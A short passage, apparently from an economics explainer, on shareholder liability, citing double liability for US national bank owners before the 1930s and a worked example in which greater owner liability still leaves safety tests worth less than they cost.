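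A cap on owners' liability would reassure investors. Until the 1930s, shareholders in American national banks could lose the face value of their shares a second time if the bank failed. If the owners in the example could lose $2 billion instead of $1 billion, the tests would be worth $20 million to them, which is still less than the $30 million the tests cost.
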